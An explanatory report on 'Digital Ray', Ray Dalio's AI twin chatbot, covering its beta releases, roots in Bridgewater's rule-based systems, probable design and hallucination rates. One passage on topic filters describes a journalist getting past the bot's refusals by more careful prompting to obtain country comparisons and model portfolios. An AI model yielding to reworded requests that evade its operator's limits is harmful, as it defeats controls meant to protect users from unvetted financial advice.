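# Digital Ray, Ray Dalio's AI Twin

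## What did Ray Dalio release in April 2026?

Digital Ray is a chatbot meant to answer questions as the American investor Ray Dalio might. People can type to it or speak aloud. Dalio calls it his "AI twin" and sometimes his "clone"; in this report, an AI twin is a chatbot meant to answer as a particular person would. Dalio announced Digital Ray in 2025, let testers in over several rounds, and promoted a beta, or unfinished test version, on the social network X in April 2026.

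Digital Ray runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model generates an answer piece by piece, using patterns from a very large body of writing to predict a likely continuation of the text so far. Sometimes it produces a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no source. Hallucinations can be particularly harmful in an AI twin because they may attribute to a living person opinions he does not hold. The business magazine Fortune raised the general risk of hallucination when it covered Digital Ray in October 2025, and reported Dalio's assurance that the bot "doesn't hallucinate", which is a bold promise for anything built on a language model.

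### Who Dalio is

Dalio became rich and well known through Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund. A hedge fund is a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy people, with more freedom than an ordinary fund to borrow and to bet on falling prices. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Ray Dalio*, he started Bridgewater in his two-bedroom apartment in New York, ran it for most of its 50 years and built it into the largest hedge fund in the world. Shibu (2025), in *76-Year-Old Billionaire Ray Dalio Wants People to Ask Him Questions*, reported that Bridgewater had $92 billion in assets in March 2025 and that Bloomberg estimated Dalio's fortune at $19.2 billion. He now chairs the Dalio Family Office, the private firm that manages his family's wealth.

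Readers outside finance mostly know Dalio for *Principles: Life & Work*, which contains many of the rules he uses to make decisions. He calls these rules principles and says he has been writing them down for about 35 years. His later books apply the same approach to debt crises and to the rise and decline of empires. In *What I Have For You*, an undated page on his newsletter site, Dalio says his books have sold more than 6 million copies in total. He also says he wants to spend the rest of his public life passing on his principles and the software tools that developed around them, and then "go quiet".

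Digital Ray is the sixth of seven entries on that page. The others include animated videos, a personality test, an ocean exploration group and a 30-hour online course on markets. Digital Ray is therefore part of a wider effort to pass things on, and Dalio's aims for it are at least as much an author's as a software company's.

### The posts of 20 and 30 April

On 20 April, Dalio (2026) wrote on X that many people talk about AI as a threat, but that he had always seen it as a partner in his decisions. He said the foundation of his new AI twin was the idea of turning Bridgewater's decision rules into algorithms, which he had discussed in his 2017 TED talk. He wrote that Digital Ray "isn't just a chatbot", described it as a system trained on decades of principles and pattern recognition, and recommended it as a way to "stress-test your own perspective for sharper, more confident choices".

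Digital Ray is a chatbot in form, since the user types or talks and it replies. When Dalio says it is more than a chatbot, he seems to mean that the replies contain his own views. Oninvest's *'Digital Ray'*, a report on his October 2025 announcement, describes him drawing this contrast. He says a general language model offers general thoughts, and anyone who wants Ray Dalio's opinion has to ask either him or his AI twin. His claim therefore depends on how closely the answers match his own, which a description of the product can't show. Dalio puts the match at about 95% on life and work and about 80% on markets and politics.

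The April post is also unclear about who the partner is for. At Bridgewater, the algorithms applied rules that the firm's own people had worked out and could correct, whereas a stranger who consults Digital Ray gets somebody else's rules. In October, as Fortune reported, Dalio distinguished between people who want access to the thinking of the person copied and the person copied, who gains a "thought partner", but the April post combines the two uses. Of the two things it offers the public, the "stress-test" is more modest and, I think, easier to defend, because users who already have a view can test it against Dalio's principles and still decide for themselves.

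The post did not link to the product. A minute later Dalio added a reply that linked to a guest page on the Digital Ray website and asked for feedback "to make it better". On 30 April, ten days later, he wrote in another post that AI was not about replacing humans, and that the most valuable thing he could do was to capture and refine his principles on life, work, geopolitics and investing. He said the AI twin turned them into "a public resource, available beyond my own time limitations". He repeated that Digital Ray was in beta and invited people to try it.

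### What a user gets

Dalio's newsletter page describes Digital Ray as "AI-powered mentorship" and recommends it to people who want coaching. Users can converse with it by text or voice. After a voice conversation, they can choose to have the audio transcribed and saved to their chat history, an option Dalio described in Markets Media's *Ray Dalio Launches "Digital Ray"* (2025). If users allow it, the system also collects information about them to personalize later conversations.

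One source of such information is PrinciplesYou, the personality test on Dalio's list. Dalio commissioned the test, which takes about 40 minutes, from Adam Grant, Brian Little and John Golden, three specialists in psychological testing. Digital Ray can draw on a user's results when it answers, so two people who ask the same question may get different advice.

Digital Ray covered life and work first. In the autumn of 2025, Dalio was still preparing it to answer questions about markets and the economy, which are presumably what many of his followers most wanted to ask about.

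### Earlier releases

IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio's 'Digital Ray' AI Twin Thinks Like Him* reported that Dalio "unveiled" the beta on 20 April. By then outsiders had been using versions of it for the better part of a year:

- **Mid-2025.** Testers began using a text version. In the statement that Markets Media published on 7 October, Dalio said this first version had been in beta for "a few months".
- **By 7 October 2025.** Dalio announced a second beta, with voice, and a sign-up form. He wanted people who would use it actively and report back. The announcement may be a little older than the news coverage, because Krasnova, in *Oninvest has been testing Ray Dalio's AI-clone for two weeks*, dates a very similar statement to September.
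- **15 October 2025.** Dalio asked his followers on X and LinkedIn for questions about gold, and said he would use the questions and his answers to "educate" the AI twin. Shibu counted 476 responses on X that day. Oninvest later put the total at almost 800.
- **20 October 2025.** In a post on X, Dalio invited people to try "this V1" and promised "unlimited conversations". Fortune noted that the beta had a waiting list.
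- **21 November 2025.** Invitations to the beta went out by email. A reporter for Fortune (2025) spent an hour with the chatbot and published the results three days later.
- **End of January 2026.** Krasnova, a correspondent for the investment news site Oninvest, got access after signing up for the test, and used it for about two weeks.
- **20 and 30 April 2026.** Dalio promoted the beta in the two posts on X, with the link to the guest page.

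Sources disagree on when the work began. Fortune reported Dalio as saying that in 2022 he began work on the language model that became his AI twin, while Shibu, citing Business Insider, gives 2024. Both could be right if Dalio first experimented with Bridgewater material in 2022 and decided to build something for the public in 2024, but neither article says so.

Digital Ray had several reported launches and versions between mid-2025 and April 2026, but none was the release of a finished product. Markets Media announced a launch in a headline on 7 October 2025, Fortune called the bot "freshly launched" in late November, and IBTimes UK reported its unveiling in April 2026. Dalio's own labels added to the confusion. He called the mid-2025 text beta the "first version", then used "V1" for what he offered on 20 October, after voice had been added. "Beta" can also mean anything from a test by selected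 volunteers to a link posted publicly on X.

### What April changed

The most likely change in April was to who could use Digital Ray. In October 2025, people who wanted to test it filled in a form and waited, and Krasnova's account suggests that the wait could be long. She says she signed up after a statement she dates to September and was admitted at the end of January, though she doesn't give the exact date she signed up. In April, Dalio posted a public link and told readers to explore.

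It is unclear whether this ended the waiting list, which Dalio did not mention in either April post. The word "guest" suggests a trial without a full account, and he may have kept the sign-up procedure for people who wanted more, such as saved conversations or answers tailored to their personality test results. *What I Have For You* supports that reading, since it still had an invitation to "sign up for the beta" in June 2026, but Dalio may have written those lines before April and never revised them. The April link seems to have given the public a more direct way in, though the terms of access are unclear.

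Nothing in the April posts points to a new model or new abilities. The voice feature and the work on markets both dated from the previous autumn. Months of feedback probably led to some changes between January and April, and the answers may well have improved, but Dalio listed no changes. The press tests by Fortune and Krasnova covered the versions of November 2025 and early 2026, so visitors who followed the April link may have used a somewhat different system.

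### Availability in December 2026

Dalio does not appear to have announced an end to the beta. The most recent evidence of its status is the June version of the newsletter page, which is weak evidence for the reason just given. He remains interested in the idea. In LiveNews.co.nz's *Investment Advisers are Either Going to Be on the Crest of This AI Wave* (2026), a press release from a conference in Singapore on 6 October, he urges investors to develop "their version" of AI, one that reflects their own values and thinking, and to challenge its output. That advice is about building one's own AI partner, not using Dalio's.

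Digital Ray has no public price. On his newsletter page, Dalio labels the videos, the *Principles in Action* app and the personality test as free, but doesn't say whether Digital Ray is. Neither Fortune's reporter nor Krasnova mentions paying, so the test rounds were probably free. It is not known whether Dalio plans to charge for a finished version, or how much.

He has not published a list of supported languages either. Oninvest published Krasnova's article in English translation, but she does not say which language she used with the chatbot.

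The number of users is the most noticeable gap, because Dalio usually shares such figures. The same page lists more than 50 million views for the videos and more than 420,000 downloads for the app, but no figures for Digital Ray. The April posts had about 87,600 and 75,000 views on X when copies were made, but a view only means that the post appeared on someone's screen. Dalio has not said how many of those people followed the link or came back for a second conversation.

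## How did Dalio's written rules lead to an AI twin?

When Dalio promoted Digital Ray in April 2026, he presented it as the latest in a line of software that goes back decades at Bridgewater. By his account, the firm first computerized its investment rules, then built tools for managing staff, including an app that gave advice based on his principles. Language models later let people outside the firm talk to something similar. Good evidence supports most of this history, but it is harder to establish how much of each program was reused in the next, because a system that trades oil and a chatbot that discusses careers may work very differently.

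### Investment rules a computer can run

In the early 1980s Dalio correctly forecast a Latin American debt crisis, then bet that it would drag down the US economy and stock market, but stocks went up. In his 2017 TED talk, *How to Build a Company Where the Best Ideas Win*, Dalio recalled letting almost all his staff go and borrowing $4,000 from his father to pay family bills. After that, he says, he stopped assuming he was right and started asking how he knew. He wrote down what he would do differently next time, and those notes became his principles.

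Bridgewater turned the investment principles into algorithms, creating an expert system, which is software that applies decision rules written by people rather than patterns learned from data. Dalio's simplest illustration combines two rules for home heating into one that turns on the heat if the temperature is below 68 degrees Fahrenheit and the time is not between midnight and 5 a.m. Anyone can read that rule, predict what it will do, and change it.

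An investment rule has the same form, though its conditions are much harder to get right. FA Magazine's *In Dalio's Quest To Outlive Himself, Principles To Become Law*, a Bloomberg profile from 2017, gives the example of a thesis that geopolitical risk raises oil prices, and outlines what Bridgewater did with such an idea. The firm keeps its actual rules secret, so the numbers here are only an illustration:

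1. An analyst turns the idea into a rule: if an index of political tension rises above 70, buy oil, and if it drops below 50, sell.
2. A computer runs the rule on past data. It finds each occasion when the index passed 70 and calculates what a purchase would have earned or lost. Staff repeat this "back-test" for other periods and countries, because a rule that works only in the 1990s may have worked by luck.
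3. If the rule survives, Bridgewater adds it to the others. When the index next reaches 75, the system generates an order to buy oil.
4. If the trade loses money, staff look for what they missed. Perhaps a recession was cutting demand for oil, in which case they add a condition about industrial output and test the longer rule.

Staff often had to carry out the last step, because about 35% to 40% of the bets lost money. In 2017 the algorithms covered 150 markets, and the firm revised or added 5% to 10% of the algorithms each year. Fortune (2009) had already described much the same method, including simulations "across time and around the world", so this part of Dalio's account predates Digital Ray.

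At Bridgewater, a person started with a belief about cause and effect, and the computer tested and applied it. Some other funds instead use computers to search market data for patterns. Dalio also kept making his own decisions and compared them with the computer's. In the TED talk he says the computer's were "a lot better" because it was faster, could process more information and was less emotional, but he gives no figures.

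### Rating colleagues and weighting their votes

Most of the TED talk is about applying the same approach to people. Dalio's main example is the Dot Collector, an app that Bridgewater's staff used to rate one another during meetings. Each person chose an attribute from a list of a few dozen and gave a colleague a score from 1 to 10. Dalio shows a meeting from a week after the 2016 US election, in which researchers discussed what a Trump presidency would mean for the economy. Jen, a 24-year-old just out of college, gave Dalio a 3 for his balance of open-mindedness and assertiveness, and everyone could see the score.

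By the time of the Bloomberg profile, Bridgewater had collected about 3 million of these "dots", or roughly 2,000 per employee. Each employee had a "Baseball Card" with ratings on about 75 attributes, which any colleague could look up.

The ratings also affected votes. Bridgewater gave more weight to the votes of people it judged to have a better record on the question, a practice Dalio calls believability weighting. Suppose three people vote on whether to buy a bond. Two have a weight of 1 each and vote yes, and one has a weight of 3 and votes no. The proposal would pass 2 to 1 in an unweighted vote, but it fails 3 to 2 when the weights are added up. Dalio showed his audience a real vote in which the weighting reversed the majority.

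Setting the weights is harder than adding up the votes. If the third person's weight were 2, the vote would be a tie, and if it were any lower, yes would win, so whoever sets the weights can decide a close vote in advance. Bridgewater used colleagues' ratings to set them, but the Dot Collector counted ratings from believable colleagues more heavily, which makes the method circular. It can still work, but the system has to start with someone who is assumed to be believable, and a good deal depends on who that is.

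### From the Coach app to PriOS

The Bridgewater tool most like Digital Ray was an app called Coach. Employees with a problem could use it to find the principles that applied and get guidance toward a decision. The Bloomberg profile also lists related apps, including a Dispute Resolver for disagreements between colleagues and a Pain Button, which Dalio said was "like a psychologist," for employees to work out why they felt embarrassed or confused.

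Dalio has since written on X that he built a coach as an app so that the people he worked with could ask questions and use his way of making decisions, and that language models had made the process more seamless and useful, Asianet Newsable reported. Even before language models, Coach's advice was harder to judge than the trading rules, because a trade makes or loses a known amount of money, while advice about a difficult colleague may take years to prove good or bad, if anyone keeps track.

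Dalio then wanted software that would direct employees' work as well as give advice. *The World's Biggest Hedge Fund is Embedding Its Founder's Brain* (Morris, 2016) relayed a Wall Street Journal report on the project, which had several names, including "The Book of the Future" and the Principles Operating System, or PriOS. The software was meant to take in peer reviews and test results, assign people to tasks, and give them detailed instructions on how to approach the work and use their time. It would also guide hiring, firing and promotion. David Ferrucci, who had led the development of IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, ran the project. One employee told the Journal that it was "like trying to make Ray's brain into a computer," a remark that Business Insider's *The world's largest hedge fund is building an AI engine* repeated.

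The main motive seems to have been succession. People at Bridgewater spoke of the "Ray gap", the difference between how Dalio had done things and what the remaining staff could do without him. In 2017 the company said its programs could automate about three-quarters of its management decisions within five years, and Dalio was thinking about releasing the code to other organizations. Neither he nor Bridgewater appears to have announced reaching that target. It was extremely ambitious for software of that period, and many management decisions have no past data to test a rule on.

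Dalio kept explaining his approach in public. GIC's *Principles to Algos to Success* (2020) covers his 2019 keynote on his "systemised approach to decision-making" at the Bridge Forum, an event GIC had helped create. GIC is one of Singapore's state investment funds and, according to Bloomberg's sources, a part-owner of Bridgewater. Dalio also had some of Bridgewater's in-house tools, including the Dot Collector, rebuilt for people outside the firm.

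### Did the work begin in 2022 or 2024?

Both start dates for the AI twin fall around the time Dalio turned from his firm to the public. Fortune (2025) reported that the work he dated to 2022 included uploading decades of data that Bridgewater had first collated. In October 2022, he gave up his voting rights at Bridgewater and his post as one of its chief investment officers. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. The 2022 date probably refers to gathering and uploading material, which would have been useful whichever model he eventually used.

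The 2024 date fits better with the start of a product. That year, Financial News' *Ray Dalio plans AI version of landmark Principles coaching* reported that he was still planning to bring his mentorship and coaching to the masses through conversations with generative AI. He already wanted the conversations to be free of "hallucinations", as he later promised Digital Ray would be.

### What changed with language models

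A manager might ask what to do about a creative employee who keeps missing deadlines. In his TED talk, Dalio recommends pairing such a person with someone reliable. An expert system could store this advice as a rule, such as "if creativity is above 7 and reliability is below 4, suggest a partner whose reliability is above 7." The manager could read the rule, see which scores triggered it, and check how earlier pairs had worked out.

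A language model with Dalio's writings among its sources might well give the same advice, probably in a more sympathetic tone. It generates text in the manner of those sources, but contains no line that states the rule. If the advice turns out badly, nobody can open the program and add the missing condition. Developers can change the model's instructions or source material, but they then have to ask the question again, preferably many times and in different words, to learn what the change did.

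A language model has a large advantage over an if-then program because it can respond to almost any description in ordinary words. An if-then program fails when a user describes a situation its programmers did not foresee, and most people's problems at work are at least partly of that kind. In 2017, Ferrucci's own company was working on systems that could grasp the meaning of language and also explain how they had reached an answer. Language models can now largely handle the conversation. They will also explain their answers if asked, but the explanation is more generated text and may not match how they reached the answer.

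*A.I. bull at the world's biggest hedge fund warns about using chatbots* (Taylor, 2023) reported that Greg Jensen, then one of Bridgewater's chief investment officers and an early investor in OpenAI, called picking stocks with language models "a hopeless path". He said they were "bad at precision", whereas statistical models were precise about the past but "terrible about the future". He wanted to combine the two, with the language model proposing theories and other techniques judging them. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* describes the project he leads to build an "artificial investor" that matches or exceeds human experts. That project seems closer to a successor to the old trading system than Digital Ray, which looks more like a successor to Coach.

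### Is the expert system really the foundation?

In his April post, Dalio called the conversion of Bridgewater's rules into algorithms the foundation of his AI twin. That is a fair description of where the idea came from, since both projects drew on his written principles. He wrote them for people, Bridgewater encoded some of them for computers, and his team has now given them to a language model along with his books and interviews. The habit of consulting a machine also carried over.

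Nothing public suggests that Digital Ray runs Bridgewater's trading algorithms or checks its answers against them. In November 2025 Fortune listed Dalio's books and public speeches among the training materials. The data that Bridgewater "first collated" could include more than these, even recordings, since the firm taped almost all its meetings, but Dalio has not said so. Bridgewater also has an obvious commercial reason to keep its live trading rules out of a public chatbot. When Oninvest tested the AI twin in early 2026, the twin restated principles and avoided specific numbers, as one would expect if it had only descriptions of the rules and no access to the rules themselves.

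So even if the trading algorithms succeeded, that isn't evidence that the chatbot gives good advice. The two are also tested differently. Bridgewater back-tested a rule to find out whether it would have made money, while Dalio and his helpers check Digital Ray's answers by hand to see "if it's what I would actually say", as IBTimes UK quoted him. An answer can pass that check and still be wrong, because Dalio himself can be wrong, as he was in his forecast in the early 1980s.

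Dalio still advises professionals to invest by set rules. At the Singapore conference in October 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz, he said AI could help define and back-test decision criteria, but that investors still needed clear criteria and a game plan.

### The dispute over *The Fund*

This account assumes that Bridgewater worked roughly as Dalio says it did. Rob Copeland, a New York Times reporter who had covered hedge funds for the Wall Street Journal, disputes that in *The Fund*, his November 2023 history of the firm.

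According to The Deep Dive's *Ray Dalio Couldn't Stand Not Being the Most 'Believable' Person at Bridgewater*, Copeland writes in his book that two employees once scored higher than Dalio for believability, and that Dalio was unhappy about it. A new rule then made him the baseline for everyone else's score, which left his own rating "numerically bulletproof to negative feedback". Dalio and Bridgewater have not answered this charge specifically in their main public statements. The closest thing to a reply is from 2017, when the company told Bloomberg that Dalio's rating was among the highest but that other believable employees could still overrule him. Former employees who had left within a few years told the same reporters that everyone had to bend to Ray's way.

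The company's statement and Copeland's charge could both be true. If Dalio's weight were fixed at 3, two colleagues with weights of 2 could still outvote him by 4 to 3. But with his weight fixed, a score like Jen's would appear on everyone's screen without lowering his standing. The Dot Collector would then be a weaker check on the boss than the TED audience had reason to believe.

Copeland's other main charge is about investing. According to Publishers Weekly's short review, *The Fund*, he found that Dalio's "haphazard guesses" often directed decisions, despite Dalio's claims of a strictly rational trading system. Wainewright's review, also titled *The Fund* (2023), describes the book's premise as the possibility that Bridgewater has no investment secret. Axios' *Crying staff, strippers, filthy poems* (2023) reports that Copeland found no sign of ultra-sophisticated quantitative techniques.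 It adds that Ferrucci, who had expected to model the economy, worked on an app version of the principles and never on investing.

In *Principled Thinking and AI Need to Go Together*, Dalio, by contrast, credits computerized decision-making with "whatever success" he, Bridgewater and his family office have had. In *Ray Dalio on AI*, an extract from his book on national debt, Dalio (2025) says that he and Bridgewater have invested through expert systems "for decades". Bridgewater called the overall narrative of the book criticizing it "ridiculous" and said the book's portrayal of the company was false and misleading.

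Axios's point about technique matters little, because Bridgewater never needed exotic mathematics to follow rules. The claim that guesses often replaced the rules is much more serious, and outsiders can't check it without trading records. The flagship fund's historic average return was 12% a year, but it returned only 2.5% from the start of 2012 to mid-2017. These returns don't settle the question, because good rules can stop working and a good guesser can be lucky for a long time.

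In reply, Dalio and the firm have mostly discussed Copeland's reliability and the workplace. In *Statement on a Recent Book about Ray Dalio and Bridgewater Associates*, Dalio calls the book a sensational tabloid work by a man Bridgewater had turned down for a job, and says Copeland relied on dismissed employees. He points out that about a third of the staff have stayed more than ten years and that the average client has stayed for 12. Those figures are relevant to whether Bridgewater was a miserable place to work, but much less relevant to the ratings or the trades. In an email quoted by Institutional Investor, Nir Bar Dea, Bridgewater's chief executive, told staff that answering point by point would be "a big distraction".

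Dalio also says the preface admits to "made-up dialogue", but The Deep Dive found no such admission. According to the preface, some of the dialogue comes from the speakers and some from others who were in the room or were briefed afterward, which is weaker than a recording but isn't invention. In *Speaking at a Fortune event, Ray Dalio publicly addresses the bombshell book*, Mathews (2023) reported that Dalio told a conference later in November 2023 that a fact checker had found "over 400" points that Copeland had made up. Mathews noted that Dalio did not mention the book's extensive on-the-record sourcing.

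Mathews reprints an exchange from the book that bears on whether software can hold Dalio's principles. Jon Rubinstein, a former Apple executive who briefly helped run Bridgewater, told Dalio that 375 principles could not really be principles and were "an instruction manual". Instructions would be easier to program, but in Copeland's account Dalio answered that nobody could simply memorize the principles and absorb them, and that the only way to understand them was to live them. If he did say that, it fits awkwardly with his later decision to offer them through a language model.

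The charge about investing matters more for Digital Ray than the one about ratings, because the model's main sources are Dalio's own descriptions of how he makes decisions. If he often traded on hunches, his books and speeches describe a more orderly investor than he was, and Digital Ray would imitate that investor. Some users might get better advice as a result, but they would not be getting the method behind Bridgewater's returns.

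## How is Digital Ray built, and how does it produce an answer?

Dalio has said a fair amount about the material that went into Digital Ray but very little about the software that uses it. The most likely design combines another company's language model with instructions to answer as Dalio would and a searchable store of his writings, but he has not confirmed this. The details matter because developers could build a careful or a careless AI twin from the same books.

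### What Dalio has disclosed

Most of what outsiders know comes from Dalio's own statements, as journalists reported them:

- His team used material from about 40 years, including his written principles and his answers to questions, according to Oninvest. IBTimes UK also lists books and interviews, and Krasnova lists recordings and speeches.
- He planned to add followers' questions about gold, with his answers to them. He had not answered any when Shibu covered the request, and had not said how many he would take on.
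- He and some helpers check replies by hand.
- Testers have rated the conversations, and the two percentages he gives for its likeness to him come from them, as Fortune reported.
- An algorithm collects news articles, social media posts and interviews given by Dalio, which keeps the answers current. Fortune reported this in November 2025 without naming a source.
- The statement that Markets Media published covers the voice feature, the saved transcripts and the optional memory of the user.

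Dalio's answers to followers' questions can fill gaps left by his books. One person on LinkedIn asked him for the best form in which to own gold and for recommended platforms. A book about principles is unlikely to cover platforms. Even a refusal to recommend one would be useful, because his AI twin should then refuse too.

Digital Ray's collection of recent statements stays current only while Dalio keeps making them. Fortune pointed out that if Digital Ray is still in use after he dies, it will have no up-to-date material from him for judging the economy. This is a limitation for a project he describes as a way to pass on what he knows.

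### What he has not disclosed

Dalio has not named the underlying language model. IBTimes UK quoted a LinkedIn remark by Ivan Salin, an early user and a health and safety manager at the brewer AB InBev, who credited "GPT technology". GPT is OpenAI's family of models, and many companies build products on it, so Salin may be right. But he was commenting as a user, and some people call any chatbot "GPT".

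Dalio also has not explained how his team adapted the model. In his April post, Dalio (2026) called Digital Ray "trained", which in ordinary speech can mean either that developers changed the model itself or that they only gave it documents to consult.

The closest thing to a technical document is the Dalio Family Office's *Senior AI Scientist*, an undated job advert for a post in Abu Dhabi, which does not mention Digital Ray. The office wanted someone with experience of retrieval, fine-tuning and writing instructions for language models, which covers most of the standard ways to build an AI twin. But the office has other work for such a person. In his essay on principled thinking, Dalio describes investment systems he is developing there with the newest AI.

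The algorithm that collects Dalio's latest statements is better evidence of how Digital Ray works. If he gives an interview on Tuesday and it affects an answer on Wednesday, either the system looked up the interview or someone retrained the model overnight. Looking it up takes far less computing, so Digital Ray probably uses retrieval, possibly alongside other methods.

Dalio has published no test results beyond the two percentages. He has not said how many people gave ratings, what they asked, how many replies he and his helpers have checked, or how many they had to correct. It is also unclear what happens after a bad reply. The team could rewrite the instructions, add a better answer to the store of documents, or use the correction to train the model further.

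### Written instructions

The cheapest way to make an AI twin is to put instructions, called a system prompt and hidden from the user, before every conversation. A system prompt for a Dalio twin might include instructions to answer in the first person, ask what the user wants before giving advice, and avoid recommending particular shares.

A developer can do a good deal with instructions alone. *GuruAgents* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) imitated five famous investors by writing each one's philosophy into a prompt and giving the model financial tools and a fixed sequence of steps. The Warren Buffett version earned 42.2% a year in the test, and the other four had mixed results. Returns are a poor measure of likeness, though. The Buffett version's return was about twice the long-run annual return of Buffett's own company, so the program may have been investing in ways Buffett would not.

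More personal detail usually helps. *PersonaTwin* (2025) puts people's data into templates and joins the resulting descriptions to form the system prompt. Adding a few examples to these descriptions reduced the error in estimating all five personality traits measured. *YeasierAgent* (2026) describes a system that converts personality scores into instructions about behavior, so a higher extraversion score produces a more talkative twin.

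A prompt is limited because it holds only a small part of what a person thinks, and the model fills in the rest from its general training. Giving the model a role can also encourage false precision. Investors sound convincing when they name a year and a percentage, and a model can imitate this without having the facts. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) sets out a test of whether models given a professional role reason more like experts, and lists "unsupported real-world specificity" among the possible drawbacks.

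### Retrieval

With retrieval, developers split a person's writings into short passages and store them. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and gives them to the model along with the question.

This suits someone who has published as much as Dalio. His team can add an interview within minutes and remove a passage he no longer agrees with. They can also see which passages the model was given before a bad answer, though not exactly how it used them. This gives Digital Ray some of the openness of Bridgewater's old expert systems.

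Retrieval often fails by finding passages on the right subject that do not contain the answer. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, models also go wrong when documents conflict or when the important part is in the middle of a long text. The survey cites research in which legal tools that use retrieval hallucinated up to 33% of the time, despite their sellers' claims.

Conflicting documents are likely to be a particular problem for a twin of Dalio, because someone who has commented on markets for 40 years will have recommended holding bonds in some years and avoiding them in others. Both recommendations may match a question about bonds, and unless the system accounts for dates, the model may use the older one or blend the two into an opinion Dalio never held.

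### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers train it further on example questions paired with the answers they want, which makes similar answers more likely. *Multimodal Financial Foundation Models (MFFMs)* (2025) describes a "Buffett Agent" that its developers made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on more than 25,000 question-and-answer pairs. Afterward, its replies scored about 8.8% higher on a measure of textual similarity and came closer to Buffett's plain-spoken manner.

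Even if every comment on Dalio's October request had been a question and he had answered them all, he would have had about 3% as many question-and-answer pairs as the Buffett project. His team could make many more from books and interviews, but someone would have to check that the rewritten answers still expressed his views.

Fine-tuning copies a person's way of speaking better than their knowledge and opinions. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on transcripts marked with the length of pauses and the speed of speech, so that the model could learn how a particular person talks. A fine-tuned model does not record which training examples shaped a reply, and if Dalio changes his mind about gold, developers may have to train it again. The Buffett project proposed adding a search system for current information as an improvement.

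There is also a risk of mistaking Dalio's style for his thinking. *TwinVoice* (2025) criticizes earlier research on AI twins for often focusing too narrowly on style. A model that talks about "cycles" and "the machine" in every answer could sound a lot like Dalio while recommending things he opposes.

### Rules that block topics

Developers can tell the model to avoid certain topics, or use a separate program to inspect the question and the draft reply. Digital Ray has limits of some kind, since it would not give Fortune's reporter stock tips and steered questions about Dalio's private life back to careers and economics.

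Such rules can block too much and too little in the same conversation. Digital Ray refused to comment to Krasnova on particular countries, companies, individuals or investments, which excludes most of finance. After more careful prompting, it compared China with the United States and gave her several model portfolios with percentages. A filter may be looking for certain kinds of request and missing the same requests when they are worded differently. Fortune had warned in October that researchers could bypass the limits on language models in general.

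### Voice and memory

A voice-cloning program learns from recordings how someone sounds, then reads new text in that voice. Dalio has given so many interviews that his team would have plenty of audio. The usual faults are wrong stress, mispronounced names and a tone that does not suit the subject, such as a cheerful delivery of bad news. A good copy makes an invented answer sound as much like Dalio as a correct one. Spoken answers also have no convenient place for a link to the source.

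Digital Ray probably uses a clone of Dalio's voice. Salin wrote that it "actually communicates in Ray's voice", which could refer to the sound or the style. In his statement, Dalio promised voice conversations like real ones but did not describe the voice.

The memory feature probably works much like retrieval, but with facts about the user. A program saves these facts from one conversation and supplies the relevant ones in a later one. YeasierAgent has a searchable long-term memory like this. PersonaTwin updates its description of a person during a conversation, so if the person mentions asthma, for example, it adds that to the medical history it uses afterward.

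Memory is useful in a coaching product because users don't have to explain the same family or difficult boss every week. But stored facts go out of date, and the program can save a passing mood as a lasting trait. Someone who complained about work after a bad Monday might still get advice about quitting months later. Dalio has not said what the memory feature saves.

### One question, from typing to spoken reply

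Digital Ray's design is private, so this example only illustrates how a system with all these parts could work. A user types, "Should I leave a secure job to start a company?"

1. The software searches its notes on the user, who has allowed it to keep them. It finds that she has two children and enough savings for eight months, and that a personality test rated her as creative but disorganized.
2. A filter compares the question with the list of blocked topics. A career question passes. If she had asked which shares to sell to pay for the company, the filter might have stopped her there.
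3. The retrieval program finds five passages from Dalio's work. One is about deciding what you want before deciding how to get it. Another is about his failed forecast in the early 1980s, and a third recommends asking people with a good record to look for faults in a plan.
4. The software joins the instructions, the notes, the passages and the question into one long text. It may run to several thousand words, of which the user wrote ten.
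5. The model generates a reply. It asks whether she wants independence or wealth, suggests that she show the plan to two people who have founded companies, and recommends a well-organized partner. It adds that eight months of savings would leave little room for a mistake like his.
6. A second program compares the draft with the passages and looks for claims that they do not support.
7. A voice program reads the approved text aloud. The software saves a transcript if she asks for one, and adds to its notes that she is thinking of leaving her job.

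This is a decent answer, and most of it comes from Dalio. The advice about savings is the part most likely to be wrong. Even if none of the five passages includes a figure for how much money a founder needs, the model might write, "I've always told people to have two years of expenses in the bank," because such advice often includes a number. The sentence is sensible and fits the rest of the reply, but the model made it up. If the second program misses it, the user hears it in Dalio's voice and may well repeat it to her husband as Dalio's rule.

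### Is it true that it "doesn't hallucinate"?

The claim is not true as an absolute. Researchers use the word "hallucination" in two senses, which *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) separates. A model can contradict facts about the world, such as by giving the wrong date for a stock market crash. It can also contradict or go beyond the text it has received, as in the advice about two years of expenses. The second sense matters more for an AI twin, because people consult it to learn what one man thinks.

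Dalio supported his claim with testers' ratings, which he said showed that conversations with Digital Ray were "virtually indistinguishable" from talking to him. Most testers can judge whether a reply sounds like Dalio, but very few could know whether he has ever recommended two years of savings, so they would probably rate a convincing fabrication highly.

The best evidence on how often models invent answers despite having documents comes from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026). Roig created a database of made-up facts and used templates to turn it into documents, so the correct answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them had to be invented. With about 24,000 words of documents, the lowest rate of invention among 35 open-weight models (models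 anyone can download) was 1.19%, and other leading models were at 5% to 7%. With about 150,000 words, the length of a long book, every model tested invented answers more than 10% of the time.

A model could be good at finding facts and still invent answers. In one comparison, GLM 4.5 was 97% accurate overall and invented answers to 1.6% of the trick questions, while Qwen3 235B was 89% accurate but invented answers to 23% of them. A tester who asked only questions that Dalio had already answered in print would miss most of that difference.

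These were open models, and Digital Ray may run on something stronger. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released a few weeks after Dalio made his claim. With retrieval, its answers averaged above 0.96 out of 1 for staying within the documents in all six versions of the system. The lowest score for a single answer was 0.667, in a version that filtered out so many passages that the model could have too little to work with. Each version answered only 76 questions, and GPT-5.1 graded its own answers. Roig cites a study in which this scoring method's grades had a correlation of only 0.55 with human judgments. So GPT-5.1 probably made things up only rarely, but the exact rate is uncertain, and it was not zero. Newer models are likely to do better.

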